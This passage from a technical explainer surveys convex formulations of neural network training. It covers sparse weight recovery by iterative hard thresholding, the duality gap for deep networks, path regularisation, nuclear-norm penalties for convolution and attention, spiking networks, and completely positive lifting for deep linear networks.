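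*A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci, 2025) uses this to recover the weights of an unknown network from its outputs. It takes the linear model behind the gated program and assumes that only s of its coefficients are non-zero. Each iteration of the algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, takes a gradient step on the squared error, keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. The paper proves that for normally distributed inputs the algorithm converges to the true coefficients with high probability, using memory proportional to the number of non-zero weights. Recovering the true network also guarantees correct predictions on new inputs.

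The conditions are demanding. Each pattern must switch on a minimum share of the examples, and any two patterns must differ on a minimum share. If a neuron can have two or more arbitrary real weights, a complete list of patterns violates the second condition, because neighbouring patterns differ on only one example. Allowing only the weights −1, 0 and 1 can avoid this. The constants are also so large that, even for one non-zero coefficient, the bound becomes meaningful only above about 18 million examples.

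The theorem does not cover the experiments, because they sampled the patterns and updated them during training. With ten neurons and 100 non-zero weights, the method distinguished handwritten zeros from ones with 99.2% accuracy after 1.7 seconds. A standard pruning method, which trains a full network and removes weights in stages, was still at chance after 21 seconds. On all ten digits, with 1,000 non-zero weights, the new method reached 88.7% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for pruning, but took three times as long.

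### Adding layers

The kernel extends to deep networks with little effort. Jacot and colleagues' formula works layer by layer, so the time needed to compute the matrix grows in proportion to depth, while the linear system stays the same size. In 2020, Yang proved that a limiting kernel exists for any architecture made of standard operations, including convolution, skip connections and attention. But the kernel is still fixed and has the limitations described earlier.

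The convex derivation is harder to extend because training changes the inputs to neurons in the second hidden layer, so their possible activation patterns depend on the first layer's weights as well as the data.

Standard deep networks are also harder to combine. We can mix two two-layer networks by placing scaled copies of their neurons side by side, and the outputs and the penalty mix in the same proportions. This doesn't work for standard deep networks because the neurons of the last hidden layer share all the earlier layers. Zeger and Pilanci report that applying the same duality argument to these networks leaves a gap between the lower bound and the true optimum, even if all the layers are linear. The gap disappears for parallel networks, which add the outputs of several separate deep networks.

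The penalty also has to change. Multiplying each layer of a three-layer ReLU network by the cube root of 2 doubles the output but raises the sum of squared weights by only 59%, and a penalty that grows more slowly than the output is not convex in the output. The three-layer program that Zeger and Pilanci present instead uses path regularisation, a penalty that doubles when the output doubles. For each parallel network, it multiplies the squared weights along every path from the input to the output, adds up these products and takes the square root.

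The resulting program is again a group lasso with cone constraints. Each block combines one first-layer pattern with two second-layer patterns, so even 200 patterns per layer would give 8 million blocks of each sign. *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021) trained an approximate version on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The convex models were at least as accurate as the ordinary ones and converged faster. But the experiments used SGD and Adam on an unconstrained version, so they do not show that the exact program is practical.

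Other architectures lead to other penalties. For a two-layer convolutional network without ReLUs, Pilanci and Ergen derive a penalty on the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. This penalty favours low-rank matrices. If the filters wrap around the edges of the input, it becomes an l1 penalty on Fourier coefficients. Zeger and Pilanci describe nuclear-norm programs for attention, the operation language models use to combine information from different words. The published programs for vision transformers cover individual modules such as self-attention, and do not give a convex way to train a complete language model.

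*Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) extends the approach to networks whose neurons send only zeros and ones over time. For parallel networks under weight decay, the optimal value equals that of a lasso over the possible spike patterns. Shrinking all the weights into a neuron lowers the penalty without changing when the neuron fires, so a network can come arbitrarily close to the optimum but in general can't reach it. With two sufficiently wide hidden layers and inputs in general position, all 2ⁿ patterns are possible, so the method samples them. The best convex version beat the usual gradient training on addition and a memory task and matched it on handwritten digits, but it did worse than a network with fixed hidden connections on addition in bases 3 and 5.

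The duality gap rules out only one way of building a convex program, so the same paper's claim that networks outside the parallel form have no convex reformulation is too strong. *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (Prakhya and Yurtsever, 2026) gives an exact convex program for standard deep linear networks trained on squared error without weight decay. The number of variables in this program depends on the input and output dimensions but not on the depth or the number of examples.

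Their program is convex but not easy to solve. All the difficulty comes from one constraint, which requires a matrix of variables to lie in a cone for which no efficient algorithm is known in general. A deep linear network is also equivalent to a single matrix of limited rank, and standard linear algebra already finds the best such matrix directly. Prakhya and Yurtsever present the result as a description of the problem's structure, not as a faster way to train.
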